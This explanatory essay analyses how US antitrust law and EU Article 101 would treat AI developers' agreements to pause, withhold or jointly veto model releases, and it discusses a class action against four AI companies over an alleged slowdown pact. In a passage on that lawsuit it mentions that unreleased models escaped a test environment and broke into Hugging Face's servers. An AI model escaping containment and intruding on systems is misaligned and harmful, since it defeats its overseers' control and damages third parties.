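# Antitrust law and agreements between AI developers to block or delay a model's release

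## What a joint release veto is and which competition rules apply to it

A joint release veto is an arrangement under which an AI developer may not release a model, or one of its capabilities, unless its rivals or a body they have set up allow it. The parties would be frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their motive would be safety. They might fear, for instance, that a model skilled at breaking into computer systems will reach the public before defenders are ready for it. Antitrust law (called competition law in most countries outside the United States) limits what rival companies may agree with one another, and its strictest rules concern agreements to produce less, fix prices or divide up customers. A joint release veto is, in form, an agreement among competitors about when a product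 goes on sale, and courts and enforcers in the US and the EU regard such agreements with suspicion.

A developer that fears a race gains little by holding back alone. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, each company may think itself more careful than the rest and so conclude that it should keep going, because if it stops, a less careful rival will take the lead. Felstead quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who called this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would do better by cooperating but each believes that it should defect. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, which Felstead says was because none could be confident that the others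 would follow. A binding promise, with checks and penalties, is supposed to supply that confidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for coordination of this general type in a September 2026 essay, and the law firm Holland & Knight has since analysed the antitrust risks of what he proposed.

### Three arrangements

In a withholding agreement, developers promise one another that none of them will build or release a given capability for a time, or until some condition is met. This immediately harms customers, who cannot buy the capability from any of them. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett devised such a scheme, which Felstead (2025) describes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The other developers, once notified,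 stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research. Work resumes only after an investigation and once the developers have met certain safety thresholds. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat a contract to do this as an output restriction, meaning an agreement between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of a product.

A joint release veto lets competing developers, or a committee they appoint, block one developer at a time from selling a finished model. The competitors need not give up anything themselves, and they may be selling comparable models in the meantime. To enforce the veto they need a sanction, and the obvious one is to stop sharing or supplying something that a disobedient developer depends on. American lawyers call an agreement between firms to refuse to deal with another firm a group boycott, or a concerted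 refusal to deal. Here the first firm harmed is a competitor, and the people who decide whether its model can be released have a commercial reason to refuse.

A safety standard or certificate leaves the release decision with the developer. A standard-setting body, a private organisation often made up of competitors, writes a test and certifies the models that pass. A developer that fails or never applies can still release its model, though customers and insurers may prefer a certified one. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists open technical standards for safety evaluations among the forms that cooperation between labs could take. Courts generally treat standard-setting bodies more leniently than cartels, but these bodies are not immune from antitrust law. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), whose history the U.S. Supreme Court recounted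 in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), began mainly as a standard-setting body. It grew out of a meeting that President Theodore Roosevelt called with Harvard, Princeton and Yale to review the rules of college football after 18 players died in 1905. Over the following century, it also limited what its member colleges could give their athletes, and in *Alston* the Court upheld an injunction against some of those limits.

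The same safety rule can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the developers have promised. A capability checkpoint, for example, requires a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate to pass specified alignment tests before release. If a developer may ignore the result, the checkpoint is a standard. If the developers have promised one another to obey it, they have made a withholding agreement. If they also grade each other's models at their own discretion, each developer's rivals can veto its releases.

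### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is also a felony, according to the statutory text reproduced in FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 1*. A plaintiff must prove an agreement between separate firms, an unreasonable restraint of trade, and an effect on interstate or foreign commerce. The effect on commerce is seldom hard to prove. Nobody disputed it for college sport in *Alston*, and it would be hard to dispute for models that developers sell online to customers in every state. The agreement can be much harder to prove, since several companies may each hold back a model without promising the others anything.

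Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw almost any business contract. Courts have long applied it only to unreasonable restraints, although the word "unreasonable" does not appear in the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) that a restraint can be unreasonable in either of two ways.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn a small group of restraints as a class, without examining their effects or the reasons for them. The rule covers agreements that always or almost always tend to restrict competition and reduce output, such as price fixing, market division and output restriction. Typically only horizontal agreements, those between competitors, qualify. A defendant cannot escape liability by proving that its motives were good or that its prices stayed low. Courts sometimes decline to apply the rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience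 with, or in an industry whose product could not exist without some agreement among competitors, as Felstead notes from the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on televised college football. A sports league, for example, needs common rules before it has any matches to sell. AI developers can release models without one another's consent, so the novelty of a release veto is probably the better of the two arguments for them.

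All other restraints come under the rule of reason, which *Alston* describes as the presumptive test. Courts apply it in steps, and the burden of proof moves between the parties:

1. The plaintiff must prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. It can do so directly, with evidence of reduced output, higher prices or lower quality, or indirectly, by proving that the defendants have market power (the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output) and adding some evidence that the restraint harms competition.
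2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale for the restraint.
3. If the defendant succeeds in turn, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the same benefits.

The first step can be demanding. American Express barred merchants who took its cards from steering customers toward other cards. The federal government and several states sued, offering evidence that merchants' fees had risen. They lost because a card network serves merchants and cardholders in a single transaction, and the plaintiffs had not shown harm across both sides of that market. The number of card transactions had also grown by 30% in five years. But the restraint in that case was vertical, meaning it was between firms at different levels of distribution. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it had not needed to define the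 market precisely to find harm in earlier cases on horizontal agreements, because competitors had agreed not to compete in some way. A plaintiff challenging a release veto among competing developers would therefore probably have an easier start than the government had against American Express, since keeping a finished model off the market is fairly direct evidence of reduced output.

The benefits that count at the second step are benefits to competition, such as a better product or a new one. The main uncertainty for any safety agreement is whether fewer catastrophes can count, and Felstead doubts that a court would accept that argument. At the third step, according to the official summary of *Alston*, defendants do not have to prove that they chose the least restrictive means available. The trial judge in that case struck down only NCAA rules that she had found to be far stricter than necessary.

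The "quick look" is a shortened form of the rule of reason that falls between immediate condemnation and a full trial. In *California Dental* (1999) the Supreme Court reserved it for restraints whose harm would be apparent to an observer with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics". Balsam (2021), in an essay on *Alston*, notes that since that decision a quick look can also end in approval, if a restraint is obviously incapable of harming competition. The law firm Snell & Wilmer stresses that both versions are rare and apply only to restraints that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, such as joint ventures with a small combined market share. In *Alston*, the Court refused a quick look to the NCAA, which had monopoly power in its market. Leading AI developers acting together would be unlikely to get quick approval.

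Holland & Knight call the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason "outcome-determinative" for agreements to slow AI development. That is more clearly true of the per se rule, under which developers would almost certainly lose. Under the rule of reason they could defend the agreement, but the case would be long and expensive, and its outcome less certain.

### Article 101

The EU's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by associations of companies, and concerted practices (coordination that falls short of an agreement) if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. The inclusion of associations matters for AI safety because it covers an industry body's rules even if the members have signed no contract with one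 another. The paragraph's examples of prohibited conduct include limiting or controlling production, markets, technical development or investment, and an agreement to withhold a model comes close to that description. The article applies to developers based in California if they carry out their agreement in the EU.

A restriction by object is an agreement harmful enough by its nature that the enforcer need not prove its effects. The EU courts decide whether an agreement qualifies by examining its content, its aims and its economic and legal context. For any other agreement, the enforcer must show a restriction by effect by comparing competition under the agreement with the competition that would have existed without it.

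Article 101(3) exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress; consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit; every restriction must be indispensable to that benefit; and the parties must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The parties bear the burden of proof. Unlike under the per se rule, even a restriction by object can in principle qualify, although it rarely does. The European Commission's 2023 regulation on research and development agreements, which Felstead quotes, suggests that cooperation fits these conditions easily when the parties contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. Joint safety testing may well meet that description. A bare right to block a rival's release involves no such contribution, so its defenders would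 have to show some other benefit.

### Who can enforce the rules

| Enforcer | What it can do |
|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Brings civil cases under Section 1, and alone can bring criminal ones |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Brings civil cases, relying on its own statute's ban on unfair methods of competition |
| State attorneys general | Sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under state antitrust law |
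| Private plaintiffs in the US | Sue under federal or state law for their own losses |
| European Commission | Investigates, orders the parties to stop, and imposes fines |
| National competition authorities in the EU | Apply Article 101 alongside national law, unless the Commission opens its own proceedings |
| National courts in the EU | Refuse to enforce prohibited agreements, grant injunctions and award compensation |

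A friendly Justice Department can decline to prosecute, but that decision does not bind state attorneys general, as Felstead points out, nor does it bind customers or rivals with a claim for damages. Private parties bring most American antitrust suits. In the EU, a company that has suffered a loss can also sue in a national court without waiting for the Commission.

### Four developers and a cyber threshold

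In a hypothetical scheme, four developers that earn 85% of all revenue from frontier models agree to put every new model through the same cyber evaluation, which tests how well the model finds and exploits weaknesses in software. None of them may release a model that scores above an agreed threshold until three of the four consent. A member that releases anyway loses access to the threat reports that the members share about attacks and misuse, and to the cloud computing capacity that two of the members sell.

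The model's developer will presumably vote for release, so it needs the consent of two of its three rivals, and any two rivals together can keep the model off the market. The agreement does not require them to give reasons or to decide by a set date. The threshold by itself resembles a safety standard, but the promise to hold back every model above it is a withholding agreement, at least until the members vote. The voting rule gives rivals a veto, and the penalties could amount to a group boycott. For a member that rents its computing from the two cloud sellers, losing capacity could be far more serious than losing the reports.

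The 85% share gives a plaintiff strong evidence of market power. Developers outside the scheme hold the other 15% and may release whatever they like. The four could cite them as proof that competition survives. A plaintiff would answer that a dangerous capability can still reach the public through them, and would question what purpose the restriction serves.

Counsel for the four developers would first establish who has promised what and whether a court could infer an unwritten promise. Next they would classify each restraint, since the promise to withhold, the rivals' vote and the test score may each call for a different legal standard. As part of that step, they would determine what procedure a blocked developer can demand. They would then analyze EU law, including an exception for private rules that serve a public interest and the four conditions of Article 101(3). They would wait until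 this analysis is done to estimate who would sue and how the enforcers would react, and to consider whether an agency letter, state supervision or a new statute could protect the scheme.

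## Whether there is an agreement at all

Section 1 applies only when separate firms have agreed on something. A developer that tests its own model, finds it dangerous and shelves it does not violate Section 1, even if its customers badly wanted the model. If three rivals then shelved similar models over the following weeks, a court would have to decide whether each developer made its own choice or all of them had an understanding. In the hypothetical scheme with four developers, a plaintiff could prove the agreement by producing the document that sets out the threshold, the vote and the penalties. Proof is harder when the plaintiff has only a series of delays, some meetings and a few public posts by chief executives.

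### Parallel conduct and agreement

Rivals often do the same thing at the same time, each aware of what the others are doing, without having agreed to it. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), every major film distributor had refused to supply first-run films to a new cinema in suburban Baltimore. Each had its own business reason to refuse, since the cinema would draw a much smaller audience than the downtown cinemas did. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. The Court explained that parallel behavior can be evidence of an agreement but is not an offense in itself. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a cigarette pricing case, the Court described tacit collusion, in which a few large sellers keep prices high by watching one another, as "not in itself unlawful".

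AI developers can watch one another's release dates at least as easily as other competitors can watch one another's prices. If OpenAI delays a model and Anthropic then delays its own because it is under less pressure, neither has promised the other anything. A court has no obvious reason to treat a matched delay more harshly than a matched price.

A court can infer an agreement that nobody wrote down or admitted to. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket to films his own cinemas had shown first, and that they keep those films out of double features. The distributors largely went along. Each risked losing business if it imposed the conditions alone, but stood to gain if all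 of them did. The Court inferred an agreement from this, and added that even without one in the ordinary sense, it was enough that the distributors knew the manager had invited them to act together and then took part.

A plaintiff could make a similar argument from what developers have already said about their own incentives. Felstead quotes a 2026 essay in which Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else. In the same essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. If Anthropic and its rivals later paused in the same month, a plaintiff would ask why a company that saw so little use in pausing alone had paused without some assurance from the others. Courts call such evidence a plus factor, meaning something beyond the parallel conduct itself that points to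 an agreement. The developers could answer that the same event had alarmed all of them. After a serious accident at one laboratory, every other laboratory has its own reasons to recheck its controls, including its exposure to lawsuits and its reputation with customers.

At trial, the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984). Monsanto had cut off a discount herbicide dealer after competing dealers complained about its prices. The Court held that the complaints and the termination that followed were not enough by themselves to prove a conspiracy, because manufacturers often hear complaints from dealers and may act on them for their own reasons. The dealer still won because it also had evidence that Monsanto had pressed other discounters to charge Monsanto's suggested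 prices and that at least one had told Monsanto it would.

Many cases end before the plaintiff can look for evidence of that kind. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) concerned the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Customers of the regional telephone companies alleged that the companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They had no inside evidence, but they quoted the head of one company, who had told a newspaper that entering a neighbor's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court dismissed the case because each company could have preferred to stay in its own territory without any agreement. It held that a plaintiff must plead facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely conceivable. A plaintiff who passes this test gains access to the defendants' emails and internal documents.

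### Shared evaluators and jointly owned bodies

Rivals can form an agreement without speaking to one another. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, they each deal with the same intermediary, which brings them into a common plan. The intermediary is the hub, its separate contracts are the spokes, and the understanding among the rivals is the rim. The Texas cinema chain was a hub.

Before Apple launched the iPad in 2010, it signed very similar contracts with five large book publishers. The contracts let the publishers set the retail prices of their e-books and gave each publisher a strong reason to force the same arrangement on Amazon, which was selling many new e-books for $9.99. No publisher wanted to confront Amazon alone, and Apple kept each of them informed about whether the others were signing. In *United States v. Apple* (2015), a divided federal appeals court held that Apple had organized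 a price-fixing agreement among the publishers, even though its contracts were all with suppliers rather than competitors.

A safety evaluator could end up in Apple's position. Suppose a nonprofit evaluator tests frontier models, and each developer signs its own contract promising to hold back any model that fails. If each developer would sign regardless of what its rivals did, the evaluator has several independent customers. But if the contracts take effect only when all the leading developers have signed, or if they oblige one developer to stop work when another's model fails, a plaintiff could argue that the developers had made promises to one another through the evaluator.

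Developers that act through a jointly owned company can still be making an agreement under Section 1. A parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one firm, so Google cannot conspire with Google DeepMind. The National Football League's 32 teams licensed their logos through a joint company. When that company gave Reebok an exclusive license for hats, a rival hat maker sued, and the league argued that it and its teams also counted as one firm. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the teams were separate businesses, each with its own interest in its own logo, and that their decisions through the joint company were agreements among them. It sent the case back for analysis under the rule of reason.

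OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at least as separate as football teams, because each can sell its models without the others. If their representatives sat on the board of a release authority and voted on a competitor's model, a court would very likely treat the vote as an agreement among the developers. If the board had no developers on it, its individual decisions would be harder to challenge, but the developers would still have agreed at the outset to obey them.

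### Invitations and public signals

A company that proposes an unlawful agreement and gets no acceptance has not broken Section 1. The FTC can still act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. In 2004 Valassis, one of two American publishers of the coupon booklets inserted in newspapers, used an earnings call with investors to explain how it would end a price war with the other publisher and what it would do if the other failed to cooperate. The FTC treated the statement as an invitation to collude. Valassis settled in 2006 by accepting an order not to repeat it. Most cases of this kind end in settlement, and here too no court decided whether the invitation violated Section 5.

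Anthropic's statement that it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did partly resembles Valassis's statement in form. But Valassis was describing its prices to investors, while Anthropic was arguing for a public policy that many people outside the industry also support. The FTC would have to show that Anthropic had proposed an anticompetitive deal, and a general call for a slowdown leaves out most of the terms of such a deal. Customers could not bring this claim themselves, because only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act.

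OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 charter, committing to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Felstead quotes this "assist" clause in a footnote on the race between developers. The clause by itself is a unilateral promise, since no competitor gave OpenAI anything in return. But under the charter, OpenAI would carry out the promise by working out the details in case-by-case agreements. Such an agreement would be a contract between two competitors for one to stop competing, which would plainly satisfy the first element of Section 1.

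EU law can cover coordination without an agreement, which it calls a concerted practice. The Court of Justice defined this in *Dyestuffs* (1972) as firms knowingly substituting practical cooperation for the risks of competition. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), where five Dutch mobile operators had met once and discussed reducing what they paid their dealers, the Court held that a single meeting can be enough. If firms exchange sensitive information and stay in the market, EU courts presume that they took the information into account unless the firms prove otherwise. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court held that parallel conduct alone proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation for it.

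Public announcements can also raise concerns. Fourteen container shipping companies used to publish their intended price increases on their websites and in the trade press, usually several weeks in advance. They gave the size of each increase but not the full price, and they could change the increase later. The European Commission worried that customers learned little from this, while each company could find out whether its rivals would follow before it committed itself. In 2016 the companies promised to publish fuller prices, no more than 31 days before they took effect, and to treat those prices as binding maximums. The Commission accepted these commitments and closed the case without deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

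The lesson for an AI developer probably concerns what it announces. Customers and regulators can use a model's test results and an explanation of why its release is delayed. A statement that the developer will delay for as long as its competitors do is of little use to customers, but competitors can learn from it exactly what they would have to do to prolong the delay.

### Coordinated pausing and its versions

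The coordination scheme that Alaga and Schuett published in 2023 shows how these rules apply to different ways of organizing the same pause. A developer could test its own model, pause, investigate and resume alone. Under the scheme, the other developers are also notified when a model fails a test, and they pause related work. Those pauses give a plaintiff the parallel conduct it needs, and the plaintiff can use the notice to explain how the developers came to act together. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each by how strongly it commits the developers.

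| Version | What commits a developer to pause | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Contractual | A promise to the other developers | Much higher risk, including condemnation under the per se rule as an output restriction |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests every developer's models | More defensible, but one developer's failed test still reduces what another can sell |
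| Legal duty | A statute that requires a pause at set thresholds | The problem largely disappears, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The voluntary version is safe only if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. If developers meet to discuss when each of them would pause, and then pause on those terms, a plaintiff has a good case that they had an unwritten agreement, even if they call the pauses voluntary. The shared auditor is the hub in a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Its contracts with the developers would be easier to defend if each developer's duty to pause depended only on its own test results, but the others could then continue after a rival's model failed, and most of the coordination would be lost.

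A deeper problem, according to Felstead, is that the features developers need in order to believe in a pause would also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. These features are firm commitments, notice of failed tests, checks on compliance and consequences for cheating. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides disputes, and a plaintiff would want to know the same things.

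Developers who distrust one another would need ways to check that the others had paused, and those checks could also be evidence of an agreement. Cartels face a similar problem, even if their motive is entirely different. In his 1964 theory of oligopoly, the economist George Stigler explained that cartels often fail because each member gains by secretly undercutting the rest, so the members have to find ways to detect cheating. Developers could make the pause less formal to weaken the evidence against them, but each would then have less reason to trust that the others had stopped. If they want a pause strong enough to work, they should expect to lose the argument that there was no agreement and to have to defend the agreement on its merits.

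### *Buist v. Anthropic*

A case in federal court in California will test how much evidence of an agreement a plaintiff needs. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times their proven loss). *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that they live in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they hope to represent all other paying subscribers in the country.

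The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and they argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The alleged offer is the essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on September 12. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, describes the essay's three steps: developers would give outside evaluators a place inside their companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

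The alleged acceptances came the same day from Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier", and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject internally in recent weeks. He also promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, according to his post, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

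The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July 2026, when senior staff at several laboratories signed a statement on automated AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the statement as referring to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs can argue, as in *Interstate Circuit*, that companies under such pressure would slow down only if their competitors did too. But the signatories were also asking governments to act. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together, and the plaintiffs do not object to such lobbying.

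Amodei's request for legal protection is central to the complaint. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he had written that the government should mediate discussions between laboratories or "at least enable" them, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs reply that no agency has issued a waiver and Congress has passed no exemption. Two days after the essay, Stan writes, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that their decision to go ahead proves intent.

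That inference is open to doubt. A company may ask for a waiver because it has not yet made an agreement and wants to know whether it can. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the full sentence, in which Altman said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". That work could have been an agreed slowdown or the independent evaluations he had already promised. If courts treated requests for legal clearance as evidence of guilt, companies would also have a reason not to ask.

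The plaintiffs object that the companies "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are false. They allege that subscribers will get less for their money because the products will improve more slowly than they would under competition.

The complaint contains more evidence of an agreement than the one in *Twombly* did. The telephone executive in that case had explained why his own company stayed out of a rival's territory, whereas Amodei asked for coordination by name and his competitors endorsed the idea within hours. Lehane's confirmation is the strongest fact because it shows direct contact between three of the four defendants.

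Even so, the complaint does not identify the terms of an agreement. Nobody named a speed limit, a model to delay or a date. An executive can agree that the industry should go more slowly without promising to slow down, and Altman's one concrete commitment, to let in evaluators, does not restrict what OpenAI may build or sell. The companies could have spent their weeks of talks on testing methods or security. They also had their own reason for caution, because unreleased models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest. Lehane did not mention it as a participant in the talks, and ANI reports that Musk's public reply was "Dario is right". The same contacts could be more damaging under Article 101, because a regulator that found the companies had exchanged release plans would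 not have to prove a promise.

The injury may be harder to prove than the agreement. The plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay, which left little time for any product to fall behind. Private plaintiffs seeking damages must show an injury to their business or property, and consumers who overpay can do so. These subscribers, however, do not say that their fees went up. They would have to show how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement, and what the difference was worth to someone on a monthly plan. An injunction is a more realistic aim because it requires only a threatened loss, but they would still need to identify an agreement definite enough for a judge to prohibit.

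The early disputes have been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on November 16, reported that the judge denied the request to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling keeps SpaceXAI in the same case as its rivals, but it does not decide whether the plaintiffs have plausibly alleged an agreement.

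## Agreements to withhold a capability, and whether safety can justify them

Developers that agree to withhold a capability will probably argue in their defense that the capability is dangerous. American courts have heard comparable defenses from engineers, lawyers, dentists and colleges. Courts have sometimes accepted that cooperation made a product possible or helped buyers choose one, but the Supreme Court has regularly rejected the argument that competition in some product is too harmful to allow.

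### Why withholding is a restriction of output

An agreement to produce less usually hurts buyers by creating a shortage. Software is a little different, because a developer can serve many more customers with a model it has already trained. If the four developers in the hypothetical scheme withheld a model that was good at hacking, they could sell as much access to their older models as before. But they would still have restricted output, because nobody could buy the better model at any price. Each developer could also keep charging for its old model without worrying that another member would offer something better. Security firms that wanted to find the flaws in their clients' systems before criminals did might lose the most.

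The U.S. Supreme Court's standard statement about output comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), where it called restrictions on price and output "the paradigmatic examples of restraints of trade" that the Sherman Act was meant to prohibit. The Universities of Oklahoma and Georgia had sued over the NCAA's football television plan for the 1982 to 1985 seasons, which capped the number of televised games, allowed no college more than six appearances in two years, and barred colleges from selling television rights in any other way. The Court declined to apply the per se rule. Holland & Knight misattribute the phrase to the Court's 1978 decision on engineers.

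In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court declined to treat the NCAA's limits on televised football games as automatically illegal, because a sports league cannot exist without common rules, but the NCAA still lost. The Court held that a plaintiff need not prove market power to challenge a "naked" restriction on price or output, meaning one that serves no wider cooperation, and that the NCAA had a heavy burden to justify its plan. The trial judge had found that colleges would televise many more games without the plan, so the NCAA could not claim that the plan increased output.

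The same opinion weakens the argument that a release veto is too novel for the per se rule. The Court said it did not base its decision on judges' inexperience with the arrangement. It added in a footnote that horizontal limits on price and output are generally harmful enough to justify the per se rule without a study of the particular industry.

Good motives do not exempt an agreement from the per se rule either. In 1983, private lawyers who defended poor people in the criminal courts of Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their pay. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court majority assumed that the old rates had been too low and that defendants got better lawyers after the raise, but it still condemned the boycott under the per se rule. The majority compared such rules to laws against speeding and stunt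 flying, which apply even when no one is hurt.

A dental association fared better in *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999). The association restricted how its members could advertise discounts and the quality of their work, and the FTC condemned the restrictions after a quick look. The U.S. Supreme Court required a fuller inquiry. Because patients know far less about dentistry than dentists do, the Court thought the rules might plausibly protect patients from misleading claims, or might have no effect on competition at all. The FTC later dismissed its complaint 5–0. The restrictions applied to advertising and did not limit how many patients members could treat.

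In *Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court approved using the rule of reason to judge limits on what colleges could give their athletes, even though an agreement among employers to cap pay is normally price fixing. The reason was again that college sport requires some cooperation. The NCAA also asked for gentler treatment because of its educational mission. The Court refused, noting that it had turned down similar requests from others who claimed to serve "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition".

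The boundary between the two tests is not perfectly clear. According to a Justice Department economics paper, in 1979 the Court asked whether a practice seemed designed to make markets more efficient before deciding whether to condemn it per se. Three years later, it refused to consider such a justification from doctors who had agreed on maximum fees. A developer's lawyers could use the earlier approach to argue for a full trial, but they would still have to name something the developers could offer customers only together, and a promise to withhold a capability does not provide that.

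### The engineers' ban on bidding

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to any safety defense. The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges, factories and airports. Its code of ethics forbade them to give a client any price information that would allow a comparison until the client had chosen an engineer. The client was to choose by background and reputation and then negotiate a fee, which the code did not set. If they couldn't agree, the client could start again with another engineer. An engineer whose client insisted on bids had to withdraw.

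When the government sued in 1972, the Society admitted the essential facts and argued that the ban protected the public. It said that engineers who had to underbid rivals would be tempted to skimp on the expensive testing and calculation needed to design an efficient structure, and that clients who always hired the lowest bidder would end up with wasteful or unsafe buildings. The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether he should have made one, and held that he did not need to.

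The Court explained that under the rule of reason, judges may consider only how a restraint affects competition, not every sensible argument in its favor. The Society's argument depended on an anticompetitive effect, since the ban could protect quality only if it kept fees from falling. In effect, the Society was asking judges to find that competition among engineers was bad for the public, a question Congress had settled when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the statute.

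The Court did not accept the danger of bad engineering as a justification. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm if companies make them badly, and the Court thought an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that believes competition does not suit it can ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers have done.

The Society also claimed that it regulated only the timing of price competition, because clients could bargain once they had picked an engineer. The Court answered that bargaining with one seller is no substitute for competition among several. AI developers might likewise describe a pause as a rule about when they compete, but during a pause customers could not bargain with even one seller for the withheld capability.

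Congress had told federal agencies to hire engineers by much the same method as the code prescribed, but that did not help the Society either. The Court said that although one buyer may decide not to ask for bids, sellers may not impose that decision on every other buyer. By the same reasoning, if the Defense Department refused to buy untested models, that would not entitle developers to keep those models from everyone else.

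The ruling left some room for professional rules. The Court accepted that ethical norms can regulate and promote competition, and it allowed the Society to seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In a footnote, it cited with apparent approval a 1970 appeals court decision about Wella, a maker of hair products that had stopped its wholesalers from selling salon-strength products to the general public. Under the footnote, sellers may restrict marketing for safety reasons if the restriction has no anticompetitive effect and is reasonably ancillary to protecting the public. Wella, however, had limited the sale of its own goods. A developer that sells a hacking model only to vetted security firms is in much the same position, while rivals that agree on whom to exclude are closer to the engineers.

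Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but wanted courts to be able to consider benefits other than competition. He thought, for example, that a medical association's minimum standards for certification might reduce the number of doctors and still be worth having. The engineers lost under this approach too, because their rule stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once, even if the client had given all of them complete information about the project. Developers who hope that a court will adopt Blackmun's approach would need a restriction that covers only the dangerous capability and lasts only as long as the danger.

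### Withholding as part of joint research

An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a wider lawful collaboration, and courts judge it together with that collaboration. In an early example from 1711, an English court enforced a baker's promise not to compete with the man who had taken over his bakery. The promise covered a limited area and time, and without it the business would have been worth much less to a buyer. In a 1985 case that Felstead cites, two Illinois retailers had agreed to share a building, one selling appliances and the other building materials, and each had promised not to sell the other's goods. A federal appeals court applied the rule of reason because neither would have built the joint store if it had expected the other to take its customers.

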